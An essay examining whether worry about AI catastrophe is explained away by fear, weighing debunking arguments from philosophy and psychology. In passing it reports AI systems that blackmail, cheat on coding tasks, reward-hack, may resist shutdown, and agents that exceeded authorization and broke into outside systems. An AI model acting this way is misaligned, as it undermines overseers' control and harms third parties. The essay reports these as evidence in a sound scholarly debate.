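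Vavova replies that disagreement and suspect causes are different kinds of evidence of error, and either can exist without the other. If a dictator has brainwashed everyone, nobody disagrees, but everyone still has reason to doubt their beliefs. The two can also point to different mistakes. A disagreement about how to split a restaurant bill suggests that somebody made a mistake, but not who or in which direction, whereas evidence of a bias also indicates the direction. If a reader had good evidence that dread raised the specialists' estimates and that nothing comparable lowered the sceptics', she should move closer to the sceptics' 0.12% than the disagreement alone would justify. White seems right that a belief's cause has to matter as evidence of error, but wrong if he thinks it can't add to the evidence from disagreement.

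Vavova's own principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason to think that" they are mistaken about it. In her example, you take part in an experiment where you watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill patients and find the data compelling. The experimenters later tell you that half the participants saw subliminal images that made them misread the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You should now be less confident that pet therapy works. You can't argue that you must have been in the unaffected half because you believe pet therapy works and it does, since that assumes the claim in doubt.

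The experimenter holds the same belief about pet therapy but doesn't have the same reason to doubt it. Somebody could have primed her too, but the email gives participants reason to think there is about a 50% chance that they were primed. If mere possibility were enough, people would have to doubt nearly everything they believe.

The research on affect puts the worried engineer somewhere between the experimenter and the participant. He has evidence that feelings can distort judgments of risk, because the replication found such effects on average among ordinary people. But he can't tell from this research how much his own estimate has changed, or even in which direction, since AI experts tend to like the technology more than the public does. Vavova says that people should correct a belief only as far as they can, because nobody can correct for an influence without knowing what it did.

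The word "independent" restricts both sides. The engineer can't show that fear hasn't distorted his judgment by repeating his arguments for the danger, and a critic can't show that fear has distorted it by assuming the danger is unreal and asking what else could explain the belief.

Vavova's discussion of Cohen suggests a stronger challenge to some specialists, though it has little to do with fear. A graduate might have offers from two equally good laboratories, one where most people expect AI catastrophe and another where most think the danger is overstated. Within two years of joining one, she shares her colleagues' view. If she had no reason beforehand to consider either laboratory better at judging the question, she has independent evidence that her view may be a product of where she works. Samuel Marks's remark that senior Anthropic employees are more concerned is compatible with this,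 since they have spent more time with one another as well as with the evidence.

In one of Vavova's variations, Cohen can reasonably keep his view because he has reason to think that Harvard students are more likely than Oxford students to be swayed by a charismatic teacher. The graduate might be able to keep hers if she had a similar reason, such as evidence that the first laboratory encourages its staff to argue against the prevailing opinion and the second does not.

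### Broad causes and defective ones

Critics who want to explain concern about AI catastrophe in general face a further difficulty. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, Kumar and May (2019) describe a "debunker's dilemma" for sweeping attacks on moral belief. The debunker has to name a factor that is both a main basis for the beliefs and a reason they are unjustified, and Kumar and May argue that the popular candidates fail one requirement or the other. In *Defending Moral Judgment*, May describes the dilemma as a choice between a substantial influence and a defective one.

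One of May's examples is the framing effect, in which people change their answer to a moral question because the same facts are worded differently. The wording is irrelevant, so its influence is clearly defective, but May thinks it is too small to make a large class of moral beliefs unjustified. Automatic, emotion-driven judgment is a main basis of moral belief, but May denies that it is always defective. Someone who recoils when they see a man kick a dog is judging automatically, and presumably correctly.

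The same pattern appears with AI. Headlines about extinction are the closest thing to a clearly identified influence on belief in AI catastrophe. If some of their effect came from feeling rather than information, that part was a distortion, but a small one. "Affect" in the broad sense could explain much more, but it covers everything from a film-goer's fright to an engineer's feeling that a safety test is too easy. A definition broad enough to apply to most people who worry about AI also includes feelings that respond to something real.

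The dilemma is a generalisation about the factors psychologists have studied so far, so it doesn't rule out a cause that is both substantial and defective. Hypnosis would be one example. Clinical anxiety would be another if most concerned researchers had adopted the belief during an episode of it and never examined the belief since, but nobody has found anything like this.

Kumar and May think debunking can succeed against small, carefully selected groups of beliefs by exposing inconsistency. An experiment may show that people treat two cases differently although the cases are alike in every way that matters. To test whether people judge AI by a different standard from other dangers, researchers could give participants evidence of the same quality about two threats to humanity, one from AI and one from an engineered virus. Anyone who gave the AI threat a far higher probability and couldn't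 point to a relevant difference would have a reason to reconsider. The experiment would give no reason to doubt the judgments of people who gave similar answers to both, or who had a good reason for the difference.

### Is affect off-track?

Several people who study risk disagree with debunkers, who tend to assume that feeling is a poor guide. One is Paul Slovic, a psychologist who co-wrote the original study of the affect heuristic with Finucane. Slovic regards feeling as a kind of information. In his view, people judge risk both by slow calculation and by a quick response to images and the feelings attached to them. People used the quick response to judge whether an animal was safe to approach long before anyone invented probability theory. He thinks people still need it when they calculate, because a statistic means little to someone who feels nothing about the outcome. But he also thinks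 it fails in predictable ways. For example, it works badly for very large numbers, so a disaster that kills 200,000 people hardly feels worse than one that kills 100,000.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, objects to Sunstein's view that fearful people have miscalculated. Kahan argues that emotions often express a judgment of what a danger means, given the person's values. A woman who is afraid of guns in private homes may be reacting to the kind of society that armed households represent to her, and accident statistics wouldn't address that concern. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions like sympathy and indignation can help people notice morally important features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed have agreed to the risk and whether those who profit from it also bear it.

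Coxon's accusation that his employer is gambling with people's lives is the sort of judgment Roeser has in mind. Hardly anyone has agreed to the gamble. Indignation about that seems appropriate whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 1%, so it can't help anyone decide which figure is right.

Dread seems to be a poor guide to probability. Experiments on electric shocks and risky investments suggest that the strength of a feeling can depend on how bad an outcome would be but hardly at all on how likely it is. A person who estimates probability from such a feeling will therefore tend to give higher estimates for worse outcomes, even if they are no more likely.

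Concern, however, depends on how much risk a person thinks is tolerable as well as on their estimate of the risk. Suppose two officials both accept a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe. One thinks the benefits of AI make the risk worth running, and the other is horrified that anyone would run it. Kahan and Roeser give the first official some reason to listen to the second's horror, which may be a response to something the first has overlooked, but they give neither official a reason to raise the estimate.

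The horrified official's view of how much risk is tolerable is also harder to debunk than an estimate of the risk. Kahane points out that debunking arguments about values presuppose objectivism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. If there is no such fact about how much risk of extinction is acceptable, her feelings can't have misled her about it. Even if there is, a critic can't show that they misled her without some idea of what the right threshold would be. By contrast, evidence can support some probability estimates better than others, whatever anyone feels about them.

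Some feelings may still be useful guides to probability. An experienced nurse may sense that a baby is about to become seriously ill before she can say why. Her sense is useful because she has seen hundreds of babies and soon found out each time whether she was right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. Specialists have had it with smaller matters, such as whether a new system will break the rules it was given, so an alignment researcher's unease may be informative about that. Whether it is also informative about extinction depends on how closely rule-breaking and extinction are related, and she can't judge that from her feelings.

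The affect heuristic shows that a feeling can be a reasonable guide to one thing and a bad guide to another. When people in the replication thought less of a technology's benefits after reading only about its risks, a reasonable reaction to the risks may have influenced their judgment of the benefits. Somebody who learns that AI is putting illustrators out of work, comes to dislike it, and then finds extinction more plausible may be making a similar mistake. Her dislike is a response to something real, but the illustrators' lost income is hardly evidence that AI will kill anyone.

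### Checking without the suspect feeling

Debunking arguments are strongest when people have no other grounds for a belief. Kahane discusses the common intuition that it is worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people than to divert the trolley so that it kills one. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, suggests that people have this intuition because selection favoured a strong aversion to violence at close quarters, which was present throughout human evolution, while killing at a distance is comparatively recent. If he is right, people can check whether pushing really is worse against other moral intuitions, but those may have the same sort of history. Kahane says that there are no further reasons to appeal to at this point, and that it makes little sense to look for another justification once the intuition has been discredited.

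Vavova's principle is hard to apply to the most sweeping doubts for a related reason. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. He can't assess the distinction independently, because setting it aside would mean setting aside everything he believes. Someone who has to set aside all their moral beliefs at once may have similar difficulty deciding how far to trust them.

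Concern about AI is much less isolated from other knowledge. The engineer can set aside his belief that catastrophe is likely and keep nearly all of his computer science, along with everything he knows about companies and governments. Specialists in Field's survey disagreed about whether humans can always switch off a misbehaving system and whether advanced systems will develop a drive toward self-preservation. Researchers can test versions of both questions on existing systems. They can decide beforehand which results would count as alarming, and a sceptic who feels no dread can run the same test. Many of the disagreements in the podcast interviews were about forecasts, some of which will come true or fail within a few years.

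In an example from Korman, a teacher checks the list for next term's class and finds that all 30 students are called Sam. This would be an astonishing coincidence, but the list gives her good evidence that it happened. Defenders of morality sometimes reply to debunkers similarly, saying that even if evolution gave people their moral beliefs without regard to moral truth, people can check those beliefs and see that they were lucky. Critics object that this check, unlike the teacher's, relies on the intuitions in question. Someone whose fear led him to the right view about AI could have evidence more like the list. If experiments that don't rely on his fear support his view, he can reasonably conclude that he was lucky.

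This check is limited because no experiment includes the catastrophe itself, so people have to judge how strongly an AI's misbehaviour in a test is evidence of extinction outside it. Feeling could distort that judgment even if every experimental result were sound. In Landau-Taylor's history, the pessimists of the 1920s were right about the new weapons but went wrong at a similar step. Feeling may also affect which experiments people choose to run. But as results accumulate, the answer can depend less on a person's feelings, which is harder to imagine for the trolley problem or the existence of God.

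### What a successful debunking would need

To show that concern about AI catastrophe is unjustified because affect produced it, a critic would have to establish the first four things in this table. The fifth is needed only if the critic also wants people to give up the belief however they came by it.

| What the critic has to show | How the evidence stands |
|---|---|
| Affect causes concern in the people under discussion | Unknown for specialists. Alarming headlines have a small effect on the public, perhaps through the information in them |
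| Affect leaves no real room for evidence to influence the belief | No study shows this |
| Affect is a poor guide to the probability of catastrophe | Probably true of dread. Unclear for feelings that specialists have developed through experience |
| The grounds for suspecting distortion do not assume that the danger is unreal | True of the general research on affect, but critics have offered little of this kind about particular people |
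| No other good evidence supports concern | A question about AI, which psychology cannot answer |

The critic's case is strongest on the third condition, but that helps little without the first two. At present the argument might work against a person who gives a high estimate and can offer only a sick feeling as the reason. Such people surely exist, but nobody knows how common they are, and Hubinger and Coxon have given no sign of being among them.

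In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) calls a case gray when learning about a belief's suspect cause is a reason for worry but does not justify giving up the belief. Most people who worry about AI are probably in a gray case. Yarandi thinks the discovery can still give a person a practical reason to act. The engineer, for instance, could write down in advance which experimental results would lower his estimate, and by how much. If those results arrive and his estimate does not change, he will have better evidence of a distortion than any general study of affect could give him.

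## Does the explanation still count if the belief rests on arguments?

Many people concerned about AI catastrophe reply to the debunker that they followed an argument, and that an argument's quality doesn't depend on what its author felt while writing it.

Yudkowsky (2006) gives a blunt version of this answer in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a survey of the errors people make when they think about extinction, which appeared in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. Under the heading "A final caution", he warns readers against using the survey on their opponents. He says that anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error should first refute the factual errors it led to, and asks, if there are none, "what matters the psychology?"

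Yudkowsky imagines a novel in which an asteroid destroys modern civilisation. A critic might call it apocalyptic, and a symptom of the author's inability to deal with a complex technological society. That may be a fair criticism of the novel, but estimating the yearly probability of an impact requires studying astronomy and the historical record. Yudkowsky adds that every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit the pattern of some psychological error. He is probably right, because psychologists have named so many biases, and if he is, the fit is hardly any evidence that an idea is false.

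He thinks some accusations of bias are harder to abuse because they bring the discussion back to the subject. One is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one it contains. At a congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Similarly, a critic could point out that the dozen biological weapons in "AI 2027" make its story more vivid but less probable. That would be a real criticism of the scenario, but a weak one of concern about AI catastrophe in general, since a catastrophe could happen in many other ways.

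### Errors that leave no trace

Yudkowsky's advice works well for mistakes a critic can point to, but disputes about AI are often about how much weight to give an argument. Two careful readers can agree that a capable system would have some reason to resist shutdown, but disagree about whether this supports a 2% or a 40% chance of catastrophe. If fear influenced the higher estimate, a critic might find no false statement in the reasoning behind it.

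The best reply to the "final caution" comes from earlier in the same chapter. Yudkowsky says that anyone who relies on a paper about a possible global catastrophe is trusting its authors not to have looked "just a little bit harder for mistakes" in equations that went against the conclusion they favored. Such a paper could be published with every remaining equation correct, even though bias had determined which errors its authors caught.

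He describes experiments by Taber and Lodge, who gave students political literature for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students with strong views rated arguments on their own side more favourably, even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective. They spent more effort attacking the other side's arguments and, when they could choose their reading, chose sources that agreed with them. Reading a balanced set of arguments made their views more extreme. Politically knowledgeable students were more prone to these biases because they had more material for counterarguments. Field's finding that concerned specialists know the arguments better is therefore only limited reassurance, since knowledge helps people defend conclusions they already hold as well as judge arguments.

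This research doesn't transfer easily to fear. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's suggestion that people ask whether the evidence *allows* a conclusion they like, but whether it *compels* one they dislike. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, so on this account most people should be unusually hard to convince that it will. A debunker could reply that some people have something to gain from the belief, such as a researcher whose job and friendships depend on it. But that reply attributes her belief to attachment to her work or friends rather than to dread.

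### Rationalization and beliefs with two causes

In *When Psychology Undermines Beliefs*, which concerns moral and religious beliefs, Derek Leben argues that psychology can undermine a belief when the belief rests on an intuition, an unreliable mechanism explains the intuition, and any other evidence for the belief "is based on rationalization". *Rationalization* is finding reasons for a conclusion already reached in some other way. If that last condition holds, pointing to arguments does not save the belief. But the condition is hard to meet, because a critic has to show that all the other evidence is based on rationalization.

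Someone who looks for reasons to justify a belief they already hold can still find good ones. A defence lawyer looks only for evidence that her client is innocent, but if she finds a photograph of him in another city at the time of the murder, it is still good evidence. The jury should allow for her motives when she offers something vaguer, such as a neighbour's opinion that he is gentle, because a determined lawyer could find someone to say that about almost anybody. Similarly, readers of a frightened researcher's argument should ask whether the researcher would have found one as good if AI posed no danger.

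Fear and argument may also each be enough to produce a belief. Suppose Clara reads a terrifying article and a rigorous paper on the same day, and either alone would have convinced her. The debunker is right that her fear would have made her concerned whatever the paper said, but the paper would have made her concerned even without the fear. Kumar and May require a suspect cause to be a main basis of the belief, and it is hard to say whether Clara's fear meets that requirement, since removing it would not change her belief.

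What would distinguish Clara from someone who rationalizes is how her belief would respond to changes in her feelings and in the argument.

| How the belief arose | If the fear faded | If the argument proved unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Fear alone, with the argument added later | The belief would weaken | The person would keep the belief and look for another argument |
| Fear and the argument, each sufficient | The belief would survive | The belief would survive, but only because of the fear |
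| Fear made a weak argument seem strong | The belief would weaken | The belief would weaken |
| The argument alone, with fear as a result | The belief would survive | The belief would weaken, and probably the fear too |

A psychological explanation gives a reader good reason to discount another person's judgment in the first and third cases. In the second case, Clara would have found the paper convincing even if she had been calm, so it still supports her belief, and in the last case there is nothing to debunk.

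People can't easily tell whether their belief rests on the arguments they give for it. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which an irrelevant number influenced people's estimates, though they typically denied it. He also describes how Griffin and Tversky asked 24 colleagues to estimate how likely they were to accept each of two job offers. On average they gave their likelier choice only 66%, yet all but one took it. He concludes that people have usually made up their minds by the time they can guess what they will decide. An early decision can still be a good one, since a colleague might have quickly seen that one job was better. But anyone who formed a view of AI catastrophe within a minute of hearing about it should be careful about crediting that view to later reading.

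### Convinced but not frightened

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, who later wrote a report on the danger, recalls first hearing about it at a picnic in 2013, when he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. After more reading he thought the argument strong enough to take seriously, but the danger didn't feel real, which is the opposite of what the debunker expects. Nuclear war made him think of flames and charred cities, but for AI he could only try to picture nanobots, and he wasn't good at it. He asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and they suggested "whirling knives".

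Carlsmith met some people who were viscerally frightened, but many others who were convinced intellectually and still felt that normal life would continue. He used to see this gap as a reason to be more sceptical. He still thinks it can be an important signal, but he now gives his gut feelings about AI risk less weight, because feelings lag behind knowledge about things nobody has yet experienced. For example, a recruit can sincerely say that he expects to see friends die in the trenches and still be unprepared when it happens.

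If Carlsmith remembers correctly, he took the argument seriously before he felt any dread, so dread can't have been what persuaded him to. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to his essay, describes the same order, in which the writer held beliefs about AI intellectually before holding them on a gut level. These are only two cases, both from people who chose to write about themselves. A fainter feeling, such as admiration for the people who presented the argument, could also have made it attractive. Still, the two cases show that dread doesn't always come before belief, as it does in the sequence debunkers describe.

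Carlsmith also offers a way for people to check their own estimates. If someone's probabilities are coherent, her present estimate equals the average of the estimates she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, she should think it at most 50% likely that her estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%. If she foresees that the next powerful model will frighten her into saying 10%, either her 1% is already too low or she expects to overreact.

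An estimate that predictably rises isn't always a mistake. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 42% and thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will make her more worried. This is coherent if, for instance, an impressive model would raise her estimate only to 50% and an unimpressive one would lower it to 10%. So if people grow more alarmed with each new model, that doesn't by itself show that they are panicking.

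### Who joins the field and who gets heard

A group can end up with inflated estimates even if fear misleads none of its members. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of AI catastrophe, and 1,000 computer scientists read the case for concern. They make errors in both directions, so 900 of them say 2% and 100 say 32%, which averages to 5%. Fifty of the 100 and ten of the 900 then take jobs in AI safety, and the average estimate among these 60 is 27%. If a journalist interviews only researchers whose estimates are above 10%, all of them will say 32%.

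These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is hard to avoid in any field that people enter because they think a problem is serious. It can also work in the other direction, since people who expect catastrophe may refuse to work for an AI company, or resign from one as Coxon did, and a survey of its staff would then miss them. In both cases, selection affects how much an outsider should learn from the specialists' average opinion, which is the kind of testimony used in the earlier calculation about well-informed people's concern. It does not change the merits of any argument the outsider can evaluate herself.

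Selection also affects which arguments exist. Worried people spend their careers looking for ways AI could go wrong, while most people who think the danger is negligible work on something else. A reader who finds twenty papers on the danger and three rebuttals has mostly learned how many people were working on each side. She learns more from the quality of the best arguments on either side, especially if they are better than the same amount of searching would probably have produced for a false conclusion.

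A third kind of selection affects which dangers people worry about. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people who study threats to humanity worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. A reply to the post compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. The first has a model number, so a gambler can ring the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. Climate change is like the first machine, because scientists can study it using validated models and records of past temperatures. AI is more like the second, and may remain the bigger worry just because nobody has been able to rule it out.

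Worrying most where evidence is scarce doesn't show that feelings are responsible. A debunker would expect this pattern because feelings could take the place of missing evidence, but a perfectly calm gambler would also prefer the second machine. The post concludes that concern about AI may be reasonable now even if better-informed people later judge it to have been excessive. A commenter objected that 10% is too high a starting estimate to give every danger that at first seems plausible. If 99 in 100 such dangers turned out on inspection to deserve 1% and the last one were certain, the right starting estimate would be about 2%.

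### Why thin evidence leaves more room for feeling

The same exaggeration distorts an estimate much less when the evidence is strong. In the earlier example, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 raised a reader's estimate from 5% to 13.6%. If fear made her treat that ratio as 9, her estimate would rise to 32% instead. If she started at 5% but had evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and fear tripled that ratio too, her estimate would be 99.4% when it should be 98.1%.

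*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* suggests that some people begin near 50% and ask what would show that AI *won't* kill everyone, while others begin low and wait for arguments to raise their estimate. Evidence that is three times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't would take a person who starts at 1% to about 3%, and a person who starts at 50% to 75%. If feeling influenced their starting points, an argument of that strength can't correct for it.

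How much psychology matters therefore depends partly on how good the evidence about AI is. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that it is very poor. They criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which mainly argues that present training methods will give AI systems preferences unlike human ones, and that a much more powerful system with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, not for a demonstration of an unfriendly superintelligence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new observation only after the fact.

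Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's assurances that it is friendly as weak evidence, because its makers trained it to give them. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt a co-worker's home-made cookies on similar grounds, since a poisoner might bring cookies too. They also argue that the misconduct Yudkowsky and Soares cite from existing systems, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, looks human rather than alien. They expect developers to make AI safer the way engineers made cars and aircraft safer, by releasing versions and fixing faults. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this stops working once a system is strong enough to defeat any attempt to correct it.

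The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot is trained to be friendly and the co-worker wasn't trained to bring cookies. We would expect friendly words from a chatbot whatever its preferences are, so they tell us little about those preferences. Misconduct that its makers tried to train away is more informative. But the complaint about prediction remains, since a person whose estimate couldn't be lowered by either kind words or good conduct should be able to say what would lower it.

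Some readers replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the relevant dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so logical arguments have to count. One complained that when researchers demonstrate a dangerous behaviour, people dismiss the test as artificial. Another said that an AI's preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, because a single human with that much power would also be dangerous, and wished that Barnett and his colleagues had attacked the best version of the argument. A third defended them and disputed the credit that Yudkowsky sometimes gets for foreseeing how AI systems misbehave. A successful prediction is weak evidence for a theory if people who don't hold the theory expected the same thing. In 1998, researchers had rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles.

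Part of this disagreement may come from differences in intellectual style. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thinks machine-learning researchers differ mainly in how far they follow abstract arguments when there is little directly relevant data. People can trust such arguments or be cautious about them without being fearful or complacent. But feelings have more influence when an argument can't be tested, because no result can correct a reader's sense of how plausible it is.

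In 2026 the laboratories added to the first-order evidence by disclosing that some of their AI agents had exceeded their authorization, in some cases by breaking into outside organisations' systems. Concerned readers conclude that capable systems will cross limits in pursuit of a task, and that their makers can't yet reliably prevent it. Sceptics can answer that the agents were pursuing goals that people had set, sometimes in badly configured tests, and that finding and fixing such failures is how engineering normally works. Both sides would expect some incidents of this kind, so the reports strengthen the case that control is difficult without showing that extinction is likely. Readers can examine what the agents did without relying on anyone's fear of AI.

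### Debunking the debunker

A critic's judgment that fear distorts other people's estimates also has psychological causes. *The Debunking of Debunking*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes an example. A writer named Smyth objected to explaining people's beliefs by hidden motives because, he argued, those who do it tend to humiliate others and lower their usual standards of evidence. The post points out that Smyth was himself explaining a practice by its practitioners' hidden motives.

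In 2016, the philosopher Regina Rini used this sort of reversal to challenge the debunking of moral judgments in general. Yeo (2020) explains her challenge in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, using a variant of the trolley problem called Loop. A trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. The side track rejoins the main line, so if the one person weren't there, the trolley would come back round and kill the five. Researchers found that people's judgments about Loop depend on whether they have read another trolley case first. A debunker concludes that these judgments are unreliable.

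To reach that conclusion, the debunker has to assume that what is right doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads the cases. Rini thinks other moral judgments, about particular acts, support this assumption. If those resemble the judgments about Loop, they may be unreliable too, so the debunker has to check them. Checking them requires further moral judgments, which need checking in turn. Rini argues that the debunker never establishes the conclusion unless this regress stops.

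Yeo has several replies, and the most useful for the AI debate is that a person can sometimes detect unreliability without knowing the right answers. Suppose there is a spider in either a red box or a green box and a ball of dust in the other, and an observer doesn't know which is which. A cat that always pounces when it sees a spider pounces on each box half the time. As long as nobody swaps the contents, the observer can conclude that the cat is bad at telling spiders from dust. In the experiment proposed earlier, some participants would watch a frightening film unrelated to technology before estimating the danger from AI. If the film raised their estimates, researchers would know that something irrelevant had influenced them, even without knowing how dangerous AI is.

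The regress can also be partial. Yeo imagines that the debunker's premise gains 0.1 units of justification. Suppose the debunking passes on half of this, so that trust in the Loop judgments falls by 0.05. Suppose also that the judgments supporting the premise are similar enough to lose 70% as much, or 0.035, and that the premise depends on them entirely. The premise then loses 0.035 too and keeps 0.065 of its original gain. Yeo stops there, but the loss should restore a little trust in the Loop judgments, which restores some support for the premise, and so on in smaller steps until the gain settles at about 0.074. The first round cancels the gain only if every link passes on its full effect. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the model shows how a debunking argument can undermine its own premise and still keep some of its force.

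Yeo compares debunking to an eye test. An optometrist uses her own eyesight to examine a patient's, and nobody thinks this makes her diagnosis worthless. But if she was drunk, the patient has a good reason to ignore it. Yeo tentatively proposes that debunking works when people have more reason to trust the judgments behind it than the judgments it attacks, and when their reason to trust the judgments behind it is also strong enough by itself.

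The claim that an unrelated film shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the likelihood of AI catastrophe easily meets that standard, but Hamiel's description of the probabilities as "minuscule" does not. His description is also an estimate of the danger, and a fondness for technology or a dislike of alarmists could have influenced it just as fear could have influenced Hubinger's.

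## Can dismissal of AI catastrophe be explained in the same way?

Hamiel's confidence that the danger is minuscule has causes too, and people who worry about AI have suggested some. They say that dismissers find the idea absurd, are optimists, like the technology, or aren't frightened by a danger nobody has ever seen. But several of these explanations fit dismissers less well than they fit people who have never considered the question or who think the danger is real but do nothing about it.

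### Absurdity

The *absurdity heuristic* is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds bizarre or unlike anything one has experienced. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes it as roughly the reverse of judging by resemblance, so that the less an event resembles what normally happens, the less probable it seems. Its examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, the dead coming back to life and machines thinking. The habit usually works well, as it does with the egg.

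Yudkowsky thinks that dismissing claims because they sound absurd misleads people in three situations. They may know a law that settles the matter and still go by appearances, like someone who has calculated that a helium balloon will rise but can't believe it until it does. They may ignore good statistics that conflict with common sense. Or they may be judging something whose surface features change quickly, as he thinks the world's do over fifty years. In 1913, for example, Lee de Forest's accusers said he had committed fraud by selling shares on the "absurd" promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

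He concludes that over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" at predictions would have done better to say "I don't know". A commenter objected that his sample included only absurd-sounding things that happened and left out those that never did. Another commenter defended him with an example. Suppose that calling a prediction absurd means giving it a 1% chance, and that one in ten such predictions comes true. One way to score a forecaster is to multiply the probabilities she gave to what actually happened. Over ten predictions, someone who always says 1% scores about 0.009, while someone who always says 10% scores 0.039. But someone who always says 50%, which is one way of saying "I don't know", scores only 0.001. Saying 50% beats saying 1% only if at least one in six absurd-sounding predictions comes true. So strangeness seems to be a fair reason to lower an estimate, but not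 to lower it almost to zero.

This is hard to turn into a rule. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander considers a man who hears about evolution and refuses to think about it because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. The man is doing something wrong, yet nobody has time to investigate every strange claim. Alexander rejects the suggestion that people can stop investigating wherever they like and rely on others to challenge them. He compares it to telling a child with a maths problem to ask a grown-up.

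*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same complaint using a story from nuclear physics. In the story, Enrico Fermi hears of Leo Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction and replies "Nuts!" He explains that he means a remote possibility, about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi answers that 10% isn't remote if they may die of it, and Fermi reconsiders. The website suggests that the idea may have just felt crazy to Fermi.

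Szilard's own memory of the exchange doesn't fit that reading well. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that Fermi had already thought of a chain reaction and had talked about it at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard sent word through Rabi that physicists should keep the matter secret because it might lead to bombs, and Fermi's "Nuts!" was his reply to that message. Fermi also had a physical reason for doubt, according to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He thought that a splitting uranium nucleus probably wouldn't release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. When the physicists at Columbia University measured the number, they got about two, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible. Fermi gave the danger a 10% chance and then set up an experiment to find out, so he wasn't dismissing it. Szilard says that both of them wanted to be conservative,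 but that Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

A footnote on the website responds to people who defend Fermi in this way by saying that one can always find plausible arguments against things that are true. But events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the later building of the bomb doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate in January 1939. Knowing the outcome makes it hard to judge Fermi fairly. In an experiment that Yudkowsky's chapter on biases describes, 76% of people given only the information a city had before a flood thought the flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also learned that the flood had happened, 57% thought it had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight made no difference.

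Szilard's experience in 1933 is a better example. That September, Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave a speech in which he called hopes of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers and thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street. When he took the idea to the physicist Patrick Blackett, Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Weart notes that leading British physicists thought Szilard's proposed reaction unworkable, and that the mechanisms he then had in mind were indeed unworkable. The sceptics were right about that proposal but wrong about the prospect of atomic power, and people who find fault with each scenario of AI catastrophe could make the same mistake.

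Szilard had also read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. It impressed him greatly in 1932, but he regarded it as only fiction and didn't wonder whether such things could happen. By the spring of 1934, after he had thought of the chain reaction, he took the book seriously enough to want his patent on the idea kept secret. Szilard's first response suggests that a story can make a real possibility seem like fiction, which is the opposite of the effect Hamiel attributes to films about murderous robots.

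The evidence that absurdity causes dismissal of AI catastrophe in particular is anecdotal. Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the danger. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that people in the White House also laughed when somebody first raised the subject there. Laughter suggests that an idea sounds absurd, but Carlsmith later changed his mind. A proper test could give one group an argument in the vocabulary of engineering and another group the same argument in the vocabulary of science fiction, then ask both how likely the conclusion is.

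### Optimism

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot later reported that people revise their expectations more when news is better than they expected than when it is worse. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (The New Republic, 2012), written just after Hurricane Sandy, Sunstein uses this kind of optimism to explain why some people ignored official hurricane warnings. He says they believe they are "peculiarly immune from serious risks".

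Psychologists including Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and Punit Shah have objected that much of this evidence may be a statistical illusion. Suppose five students in a hundred will get a certain disease, and every student knows whether he is one of them. The 95 healthy students correctly say that their risk is a little below average, and mark −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. The other five have a risk far above average, but they can mark only +3. The average answer is then −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. Shah and colleagues raised a related objection to Sharot's result, showing that simulated people with no bias could appear to respond more to good news than to bad. Sharot has defended the finding, and the dispute continues.

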